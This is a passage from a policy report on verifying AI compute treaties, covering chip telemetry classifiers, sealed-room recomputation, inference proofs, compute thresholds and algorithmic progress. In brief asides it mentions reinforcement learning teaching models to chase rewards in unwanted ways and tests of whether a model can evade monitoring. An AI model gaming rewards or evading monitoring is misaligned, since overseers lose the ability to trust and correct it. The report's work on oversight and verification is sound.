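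In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether training can be identified from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 programs on nine chip models. A classifier using the readings distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. The readings contain no weights, data or code, so an operator would reveal little by sharing them.

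The researchers then tried to fool their own classifier. In each of five rounds, they disguised training as something else and retrained the classifier on the disguises. It averaged 95.2% accuracy on types of disguise it had not seen before. It detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that ran on several chips at once, which matters more for a treaty than training on one chip. It did worst when the evader had a copy of an earlier version to study for weaknesses. Accuracy on new disguises of this kind fell to between 43% and 87%.

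False alarms could be a bigger problem in practice. The classifier misclassified about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips used only to answer customers' questions would produce about 3,000 false alarms each time inspectors checked every chip. Inspectors could set a stricter standard or wait for repeated alarms, but they would then miss some real training. The classifier seems better suited to choosing which chips to inspect than to proving a violation.

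The tests also used at most eight chips at a time, and their results hold only if the readings are genuine. An operator that controls a machine's software could report false readings. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the remaining problem is to build hardware that protects the readings from tampering.

Inspectors could instead measure the power themselves. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes an experiment with a coil that picks up the current flowing to a single Nvidia H200 chip. From 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI, a classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. The researchers also disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the others. It caught at least 99% of the training under three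 of the four.

Five seconds is short, though. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) notes that inspectors may watch a chip for hours, and that cheating could start and stop within a long stretch of declared work. The paper therefore includes 23.4 hours of continuous recordings, but all the AI work in them used one small model design with 168 million parameters. A third approach, in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), infers activity from timing and memory patterns without trusting any security hardware. It offers no cryptographic guarantee, and the paper presents it as a supplement to stronger checks.

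Classifiers might also help cloud companies notice a customer who splits one training run across several providers. Seferis and Fist argued in 2025 that such runs are detectable if each company can reliably classify the work on its own chips.

### Limiting the links between chips

A treaty could make large training runs impractical, rather than try to detect them, by limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. When many groups train one model together, they normally have to combine their corrections to all the weights after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, those corrections come to about two terabytes. Over a link that carries one gigabyte per second, each exchange would take more than half an hour, and a run of 100,000 steps would last over six years. The limit would barely slow inference, because a few dozen chips can hold the whole model and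 the text going in and out amounts to very little data.

Scher and Thiergart list such bandwidth limits among the mechanisms they consider underexplored or particularly promising. Shavit thought limited links could justify exempting chips in schools and small research groups from monitoring, but did not work out how inspectors would later confirm which chips had been connected to each other.

Developers can weaken the limit by combining corrections less often or compressing them, and Rahman's finding about large runs spread over many small sites suggests how much they could weaken it. Each group could also train by itself. On the earlier assumptions, 32 H100s with no outside connection could take 90 days to reach MIRI's 10^23 ceiling on post-training. The limit would therefore do more to prevent a frontier pre-training run than to prevent improvements to an existing model.

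### Recording the traffic and repeating the work

Measuring power or limiting network links would not show whether an operator ran the program it declared. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that totals such as training FLOP, or the share of chips used for training, are too coarse for many rules that states might want. For example, a rule that only approved models may run requires evidence about individual workloads. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya, who works at MIRI, asks experts to find mistakes in it.

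In this design, network taps record the data moving into and out of the servers. The operator keeps the recordings, and the inspectors receive only hashes of them. The inspectors then pick some hashes at random, and the operator must bring the matching data into a sealed room. Computers there rerun the declared program on the recorded inputs and compare the results. The only information that leaves the room is an answer in a format both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the work matched the declaration.

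The operator cannot alter its records later without being detected, because the altered data would no longer match the hash. It also cannot predict which records the inspectors will choose, so the sampling formula applies to pieces of work as it does to chips. A state that cheats but wants to remain a respected party to the treaty has to avoid detection every time, unlike an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed and can keep trying.

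A repeated calculation is useful evidence only if inspectors know how closely the results should agree. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order changes with the software, the type of chip and the number of requests handled at once. If inspectors had to accept small differences, an operator could use that tolerance to conceal extra work or hide messages in a model's output.

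Inspectors who rerun inference to check an operator's records may often not need to allow for any mismatch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that repeated inference gave bit-for-bit identical results when the chip type, software, number format and division of the work stayed the same, even on separate A100 chips owned by two different cloud companies. The exceptions were some routines for compressed models, in which the order of addition depends on tiny differences in timing. Apart from facts that seldom change, such as the software version, the only extra thing the operator would have to log for each pass through the model is the number of requests in the batch.

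Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. Most tests covered separate parts of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, and one covered a complete pass. This could matter between rivals, because a state might use processors it made itself to check work done on American chips. An ordinary processor would be much slower than the chips it imitates, so the method would suit small samples.

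All these tests concerned inference. Training is harder to recompute because small errors build up from one step to the next. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) tested approximate recomputation for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and inference, and found that longer stretches of recomputation gave larger errors. For inference in bfloat16, a 16-bit format commonly used for large models, the errors were too large for a meaningful check and left a gap that attackers could exploit. A 32-bit format made the errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller but takes twice the memory.

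If inspectors can accept an approximate check, it can require very little computation and storage. *TOPLOC* (Ong and Ferrante) reduces the intermediate results of inference to a fingerprint of 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (words or fragments of words). In tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or number format, and checking a fingerprint took much less time than the original inference. However, the checker needs a copy of the model's weights, which companies and armies are least willing to hand over.

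### Proving which model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it, could remove that need. In November 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs for AI answers. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of a model's weights. Anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the answer can then use the proof to check that the model produced the answer.

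Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one H100 processed about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and a processor with 24 threads checked it in 17 seconds. The fingerprint took 39 minutes to make and would serve for about 16 million requests. The proofs needed about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary processing of the same text, and 94 times at the heaviest load.

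A site that proved every answer would therefore need more than 70 times as many chips, but a treaty body could instead ask afterwards for proofs of randomly chosen answers. Since a proof takes 72 times as much computing as the answer itself, proving one answer in 7,200 would add 1% to the site's computing. A site that handled 2.2 million requests of this length a day would then produce about 300 proofs a day, which would give a 95% chance of catching the operator if 1% of its answers came from a different model.

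According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens, much less than a normal conversation, and covers a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks the likeliest next token. Commercial services usually do neither. By default, a proof covers only one token of the answer. In tests cited by Solberg (2026) in *Sable*, the whole-number version preferred a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. An honest operator could therefore fail the check unless it served the whole-number version to its customers.

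Other researchers are working on these limits, with different compromises. Solberg's system proves complete answers, including the random choices, with up to 16,384 tokens of text. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would be enough to leak a secret model's weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks random parts of the calculation the provider ran, in its ordinary number formats. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computing for each answer and still pass.

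Anthropic presents its work as a possible part of "a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026). It has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its own products, according to Mint's *What is FlashProve?* Such proofs would help enforce a rule that companies may offer only approved models. They would do little to detect secret training, because it produces no answers for anyone to check. Proof systems for training have so far handled only light forms of fine-tuning.

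### Secrecy on both sides

Inspections could expose commercial and military secrets. A company's weights, training data and code may be worth billions, and its servers also hold customers' conversations. A military site may have to hide what its models are for and how well they work. Evidence that shows more directly what a chip did could also expose more of these secrets. Power readings reveal little, but Shavit's training record contains everything a competitor would need to copy the model.

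Shavit proposed a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The operator would first give the inspectors only hashes of its training records, and later load the real records into the cluster. The cluster would recompute the samples, run any agreed tests on the model and report whether these checks passed. Operators that did not want foreigners in the building could send the chosen chips to a neutral site with their storage removed.

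This could in principle answer Beijing's objection to outside access to weights and training processes, but the United States and China would need computers that both trust. Each may suspect a back door in any advanced chip the other made, and inspecting the finished chip may not show whether there is one. In Cankaya's design, devices from different suppliers therefore calculate the same hashes, and the two sides compare them. The operator also receives a copy of everything the inspectors' equipment sends out, so it can check that only hashes leave the site. Guards and cameras would have to protect the equipment day and night.

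Cankaya's draft sets a target for all this to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has yet built the whole system. A hash may also fail to match without any cheating, because a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the checking program had a fault. With millions of pieces of work to screen every day, such errors could be frequent enough to destroy trust or give a cheater an excuse. The parties would need to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch and how much more the operator must reveal at each stage.

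FlashProve does not need the sealed room, but it can still leak information. It hides the weights but not the model's design, and Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes to produce could reveal information about the weights.

Military data centres are even harder to inspect. If they were exempt, a state could move forbidden training there, and if they were included, generals would have to accept a rival's equipment on their networks. The START treaties offer a precedent, since Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random. But inspectors would learn almost everything about how to build a model from its training record, far more than they learn about building missiles by counting them. Drawing on scholarship about past arms control treaties, Shavit warns that the strictest verification may make states less likely to comply.

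*Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that inspection, even without spying, could hold back innovation and concentrate information and power in the monitoring body. The paper proposes limiting checks to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement that works through the chips themselves.

### What the methods can establish, and which are ready

Inspectors can establish different things with each method, so a treaty would need several. In the table, "declared work" means the program, model and data that the operator reported.

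| Method | Amount of computing | Training or inference | Match with declared work | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip readings or power probes with a classifier | roughly | yes, with errors | no | tests on one to eight chips |
| Weight snapshots and training records | yes | yes | yes, unless the operator can forge records | design |
| Limits on links between chips | no, but they slow large joint runs | no | no | proposal |
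| Network taps and re-running in a sealed room | yes, for recorded work | yes | yes | working draft |
| Exact recomputation of inference | only for the sample | no | yes | works in tests on several Nvidia chips |
| FlashProve | no | no | yes, for single answers | prototype |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | depends on the witness | depends on the witness | depends on the witness | usable now |

Only the methods that rely on people need little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Some of the necessary technology exists. Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell chips offer confidential computing, which hides a customer's data from whoever runs the machine and can confirm which software started on it. But it was not built to withstand a government that owns the machine and has a laboratory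 where it can take the chip apart.

If a treaty had to begin soon, inspectors could count the chips, meter the power, interview the staff and run classifiers on readings they had some reason to trust. These checks could give fair evidence that a declared site had not hosted a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, but weak evidence that it had not hosted a run of 10^23 FLOP on a few dozen chips.

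Even if these tools worked perfectly, they would not show what a model was for. Shavit points out that training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a beneficial one, and at most the code and data differ. A training record would let inspectors search the data for, say, examples of cyberattacks, but a general model trained on ordinary text can also learn to write them. Inspectors could confirm that the code matches what was declared, but only experts who read and understood it could judge whether it contains a new and more efficient training method.

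Inspectors could learn something about how dangerous a finished model is by running agreed tests on it inside the trusted cluster, but they would learn only about the abilities the tests cover. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from verification. Even if states proved that a developer had stayed below a FLOP limit, they might have set the limit in the wrong place.

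## How much does the size of a training run say about the model it produces?

Even if every method in the previous section worked and the monitoring body knew exactly how many FLOP a run had used, it would not know how capable the model was. It would know roughly what the run had cost and how many chips it had occupied, but capability also depends on how good the developer's methods were and on what the developer did after pre-training.

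### Why size is a useful proxy

When developers use the same methods to train a larger model on more text, its errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve. Developers can therefore forecast the result of a large run from a few small ones. These patterns, called scaling laws, come from observation, and nobody has derived them from a theory of why training works.

The same pattern appears in what models can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores on 38 standard tests (benchmarks) to place 179 models on a single scale. On this scale GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 2.65. They relate a model's capability C to its training compute F by the formula:

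C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to a model's score, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4's score and GPT-5's.

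If b never changed, inspectors could read a model's approximate capability from its FLOP. But b rises every year.

### How fast a threshold ages

Researchers usually express this rise as the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. An influential 2024 estimate by Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others put the fall at about threefold a year. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in ln 10 ÷ ln r years. With r = 3, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 after about 2.1 years and 10^24 after about 4.2. Under the earlier assumptions for a 90-day run, the developer would need 32,500 H100s today and 325 in a little over four years.

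The 2025 study gave a faster central estimate of about sixfold a year for the most capable models, and about ninefold for models using the best methods at each date, whatever their size. The table shows how long it would take at each rate for the compute needed to reach a given capability to fall from 10^26 FLOP to lower thresholds.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years to 10^25 | Years to 10^24 | Years to 10^23 |
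|---|---|---|---|
| threefold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| sixfold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| ninefold | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

The central estimate is a fourfold, fivefold or twentyfold fall per year, depending on which LLaMA generation supplies the value of k, and the full range runs from no fall to fiftyfold. A treaty body could not use such an uncertain figure to set a timetable for lowering its threshold, so it would have to keep measuring the fall.

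The table also assumes that the same rate applies to runs of every size, which Ho and colleagues had too little data to test. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that some inventions help more as compute grows, including the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. If that is typical, small runs gain less than large ones, and capabilities will take longer to reach the lowest thresholds than the table implies.

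A fixed compute threshold can miss a lot of progress. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, these included models that advanced the frontier, and McCandlish credited much of the recent improvement to algorithms. Willison (2025) quotes a note from early 2025 in which the writer Ethan Mollick reported that Anthropic did not consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 10^26 FLOP model either. Nearly two years of Anthropic's progress took place largely below that threshold.

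Anthropic gave an upper limit rather than totals, so its compute per model may still have grown several times over. It also said "most," so some of the largest models may be exceptions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated that Claude Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

Some readers thought the news weakened the case for compute monitoring in general. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026), an anonymous user of the forum LessWrong, noted that the figure includes post-training and applied it to Plan A, the proposed US-Chinese agreement described earlier. Plan A's designers reasoned that developers could safely publish better algorithms because monitors would watch every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN fears that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, or already are. That fear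 goes beyond the evidence, because a run of 10^25 FLOP still takes about 3,250 H100s for 90 days, far more than any draft would leave unmonitored. Anthropic's figures weaken the case for a 10^26 threshold much more than the case for tracking chips.

### The 2026 acceleration in pre-training

The methods have improved in both pre-training and the later stages, and developers measure the two separately. For pre-training they use loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. Perplexity, which Pachocki proposes to limit, is the same measurement on a different scale, and its logarithm equals the loss. By the usual definition, a model with a loss of 0.91 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and a model with a loss of 0.76 gives it about 47%.

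In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by Pachocki, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. So even with a precise measurement of pre-training, a monitoring body could not tell whether a model could, for example, break into computer networks.

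METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

METR's comparison measures only how fast loss fell. Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute or better data, so the comparison does not show that training became seven times as efficient. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investment in research and computing and a smaller part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

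Another LessWrong user, gw (2026), offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare chips at once. If so, the steep section of the curve is partly a delayed catch-up and may not last. This fits the earlier part of the curve, since the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

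The measurements also have problems. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. GPT-4o also divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which may make their losses hard to compare. But that change came in 2024, so it could not by itself explain a break in 2026.

A monitoring body that knew how many FLOP each of the 13 runs used could settle part of this dispute. If the 2026 models used ten or twenty times the compute of earlier ones, scaling would account for much of the fall in loss. If they used about the same amount, OpenAI must have found much better methods. Companies usually keep these totals secret from competitors, so outsiders know only the loss, or only an upper limit on compute.

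Faster research would shorten the times in the table above. In a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). It thought AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR did not estimate a change in training efficiency, but if the yearly efficiency gain also doubled on a logarithmic scale, from threefold to ninefold, a threshold would become outdated in half the time.

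### What developers add after pre-training

Post-training can greatly raise a model's capability without changing its pre-training loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, answered Pachocki with loss figures for Anthropic's models, and stressed that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises on problems (Kaplan, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The table shows Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

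| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Many observers found GPT-4.5, a larger model, disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. It performed roughly as scaling laws predict, with a lower loss than GPT-4o and a score ten points higher. But o1 and o3 overtook it without any comparable gain in pre-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

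Counting FLOP would not have separated these models well either. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in total, assuming that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute in post-training. If so, GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same total. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1 is 0.51 points above GPT-4o, which their formula converts into a compute ratio of e^(0.51 ÷ 0.168), or about 21. A developer using GPT-4o's methods would therefore have needed about 8 × 10^26 FLOP to match o1. The ratio could be anywhere from 13 to 70, depending on the LLaMA generation used to estimate k, but even the lowest value exceeds the ratio between the European and Californian thresholds.

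Claude models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

Some of the gain comes from computing done after training. Reasoning models such as o1 and its successors write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they usually do better when they can write more. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, reasoning and greater use of compute at inference all arrived within a few months, which makes their effects hard to separate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. OpenAI's pre-training loss was nearly flat at that time.

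The gain also depends on the tools and number of attempts a model is allowed. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of tests that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools. This is possibly because developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. Scores on other benchmarks depend heavily on the software around the model, which may let it search, run programs or check its own work. An owner can improve that software or allow longer reasoning without changing the model's weights, so even an accurate record of the training run would no longer reflect what the model can do.

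In the 2026 data, OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its earlier trend, but two capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers think models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain the discrepancy. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

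### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can also train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, which is called distillation. DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 71.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. According to Epoch AI, smaller Qwen models trained on R1's output scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters, 49.1% with 7 billion, and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. The gap was smaller on the MATH benchmark, where R1 scored 97.3% and even the smallest Qwen model reached 83.9%.

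Distilling R1 in this way takes about 4 billion tokens of its output. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so one pass over that data with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9), or 8 × 10^20 FLOP. Eight H100s could do it in three days. The total is below even the lowest treaty threshold proposed so far, the 10^21 FLOP in Miotti and Wasil's draft. Developers had already used much more compute to pre-train Qwen and train R1, but a treaty body that looked only at the last run would see a large gain in reasoning from very little compute.

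Distillation saves much less when the goal is broad ability. Epoch AI examined several cases and tentatively concluded that it cuts the compute needed several-fold. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the larger models they are based on. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but mini models often do worse on questions that need a lot of knowledge. Developers may also tune distilled models to score well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Learning to reason in many different settings usually also takes large-scale reinforcement learning.

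These limits matter for Epoch AI's question of whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can catch up. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI considered three ways for poorer companies to catch up. They could invent better methods faster, but richer companies have more compute for experiments and can pay for the best researchers. Poorer companies could also copy published or leaked methods, but the leaders can copy theirs too, and a new training run takes months. The third way, distillation, is the most promising because it helps the weaker company much more than the leaders.

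DeepSeek's R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI guesses that it took only a tenth as much compute. Several other companies built reasoning models within months of o1's release. Overall, Epoch AI doubts that these methods can make up for a tenfold difference in compute, but it says that its evidence is thin and that a breakthrough could change the answer.

Compute is a better guide to how companies rank at one moment than to how capable a single model is. A company with ten times as much compute as its rivals will probably stay ahead, because the leaders adopt better methods too. But a training run of a given size produces a more capable model each year, whoever carries it out. A treaty meant to keep any state from getting far ahead could therefore rely on compute for longer than one meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger.

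### The dispute over thresholds

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are a poor way to identify risky models. Scholefield and colleagues summarise the criticism as being that scaling laws are observations rather than scientific laws, which limits their value as a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler answer that a threshold should serve only as an "initial filter" to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They prefer compute to the alternatives because the quality of a model's design is hard to quantify, there is no standard measure of data quality, and the number of parameters tracks compute but is harder to monitor.

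The evidence since then supports part of each position. Hooker was right that the relationship would change, and o1 is a clear example. But nobody has found another quantity that an outsider could measure before training begins.

A compute threshold can also be set too low, so that it catches many harmless models and takes up their developers' time, or too high, so that it misses dangerous ones. Algorithmic progress makes the second problem more common every year. McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 FLOP alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the scope of regulation.

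Policymakers expected compute thresholds to need revision. The EU's AI Act leaves revisions to the European AI Office, Biden's order left them to the commerce secretary, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would have left them to a state agency. Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. It expects the lower threshold to affect its own models more than most, because it believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

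Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that needed that much then would need about 6 × 10^24 by June 2026. Meanwhile, developers have been doubling the compute in the largest runs about every six months. Regulators therefore have to choose between lowering the threshold to keep covering models of the same danger and raising it to cover only the most advanced ones.

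Limiting loss instead of compute would not avoid the problem. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards in unwanted ways. Companies could also use the time to find better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that such a limit would help, but less than other ways of slowing development, partly because developers could game it. They argue that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it might be allowed under a limit meant to stop it.

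Kaplan would instead combine several checks, including benchmarks of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside the company, and a delay before the company uses a new model to develop its successor. All of these require far more access than counting chips does, and the tests are immature. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

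People who defend thresholds as a first filter assume that somebody examines the models they catch. That assumption fits a law requiring reports and tests better than it fits a ban. Under MIRI's draft, runs above 10^24 FLOP never take place, so there is no finished model to examine, and the judgment of what is too dangerous to build rests on FLOP alone. Scher and colleagues accept that drawback and set the threshold low. If a more efficient method made it possible to train a dangerous capability below the threshold, inspectors would certify the run as legal.

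## How much computing does it take to find a better training method?

Finding a more efficient training method takes computing power too, because researchers have to train models to learn whether an idea works. If these tests always required large runs, monitoring large runs would slow the search for better methods as well as the development of better models. But if a few chips are enough, researchers could keep reducing the computing power needed to train a dangerous model without appearing in a monitoring body's records.

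### The compute behind 36 methods

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first systematic attempt to measure how much computing it takes to develop better training methods. Barnett, who works at MIRI, started from Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 because their developers had described their training in unusual detail. He listed 36 improvements to pre-training used in these models or their direct predecessors, including new model designs, ways of cleaning text, number formats that save memory, and techniques for dividing a model among many chips. Because he started from finished models rather than widely cited papers, every method on the list had proved useful in practice.

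For each method, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some methods need a lot of arithmetic and others need many chips for a short time. Nine of the 36 methods needed a negligible number of FLOP. Eight of those nine do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so researchers can check them with a few training steps instead of a whole run. They may still need a lot of hardware. The experiments for one of them, PTD-P, used chips with the capacity of about 480 H100s.

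Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could have developed under a strict compute cap. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s.

The list also allows a comparison with the treaty MIRI published four months later. The table sorts the methods by the total FLOP used in the original experiments.

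| Total FLOP in the original experiments | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| negligible | 9 | ZeRO, which divides a model's training data structures among chips |
| below 10^21 | 9 | the Transformer |
| 10^21 to 10^22 | 6 | removing duplicate lines from web text |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | 12 | training a model to predict several tokens at once |
| above 10^24 | 0 | |

The method that took the most compute used 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft's ban begins at 2.6 times that amount, 10^24 FLOP, and the threshold in the EU's AI Act is 26 times that amount. Two thirds of the methods stayed below 10^22 FLOP, where the draft's monitoring would begin. Barnett's figures add up all the runs in a paper, whereas the draft counts each training run separately, so researchers may have developed some of the other 12 methods without any single run above 10^22 FLOP.

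The result for hardware is weaker. Barnett could establish the speed of the chips for only 23 of the 36 methods. The missing cases include ten of the 12 methods that used more than 10^22 FLOP, so the true share that would fit on eight H100s may be lower than half. Sixteen of the 23 would have fitted on hardware equal to about 16 H100s, the draft's limit for unmonitored clusters. The other seven are all techniques for spreading training over many chips, and a small secret project would have little use for most of them.

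### The Transformer on one machine

The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the most important method on the list. Earlier language models processed text one token at a time, whereas a Transformer processes all the tokens of a passage at once and computes how each relates to the others, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

Barnett estimates that all the training in the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including ablations, in which researchers remove one component at a time to see how much it contributes. The whole project ran on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together have less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. Compared with the limits in MIRI's draft:

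10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 25,000
10^22 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 250

The experiments used 1/25,000 of the compute that would trigger the ban and 1/250 of the compute that would trigger monitoring. Under the earlier assumptions for converting FLOP to chips, one H100 could repeat them all in about 28 hours. Nobody would have had to notify the monitoring body, and satellites and electricity meters would not have detected one machine running.

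The benefit was already large at this size. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, compared the original Transformer models with the best translation systems of the time. The larger Transformer took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train and performed about as well as a combination of older models that had taken 1.2 × 10^21, about 50 times as much. Their other comparison gave a factor of about 20.

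The example has limits because the Google team probably ran many experiments that the paper doesn't report, and because the paper was mainly about translation. Later researchers used much larger runs to learn what a Transformer could do after training on a broad collection of text.

### How far the totals might be off

Most published papers leave out failed experiments, and Barnett warns that these may have used a lot of compute. The totals also exclude the earlier research each method built on, and most exclude later work confirming that the method still helps in larger models. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep their best methods secret and may develop them at a larger scale. The catalogue covers only pre-training, although much recent progress has come from later stages of training.

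These omissions make the figures too low as estimates of the computing researchers used, but not of the computing they needed, because people with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly. Under a cap, researchers would probably test ideas on smaller models and abandon unpromising ideas sooner. Even if the true totals were ten times as high, 18 of the 36 methods would still fall below 10^22 FLOP.

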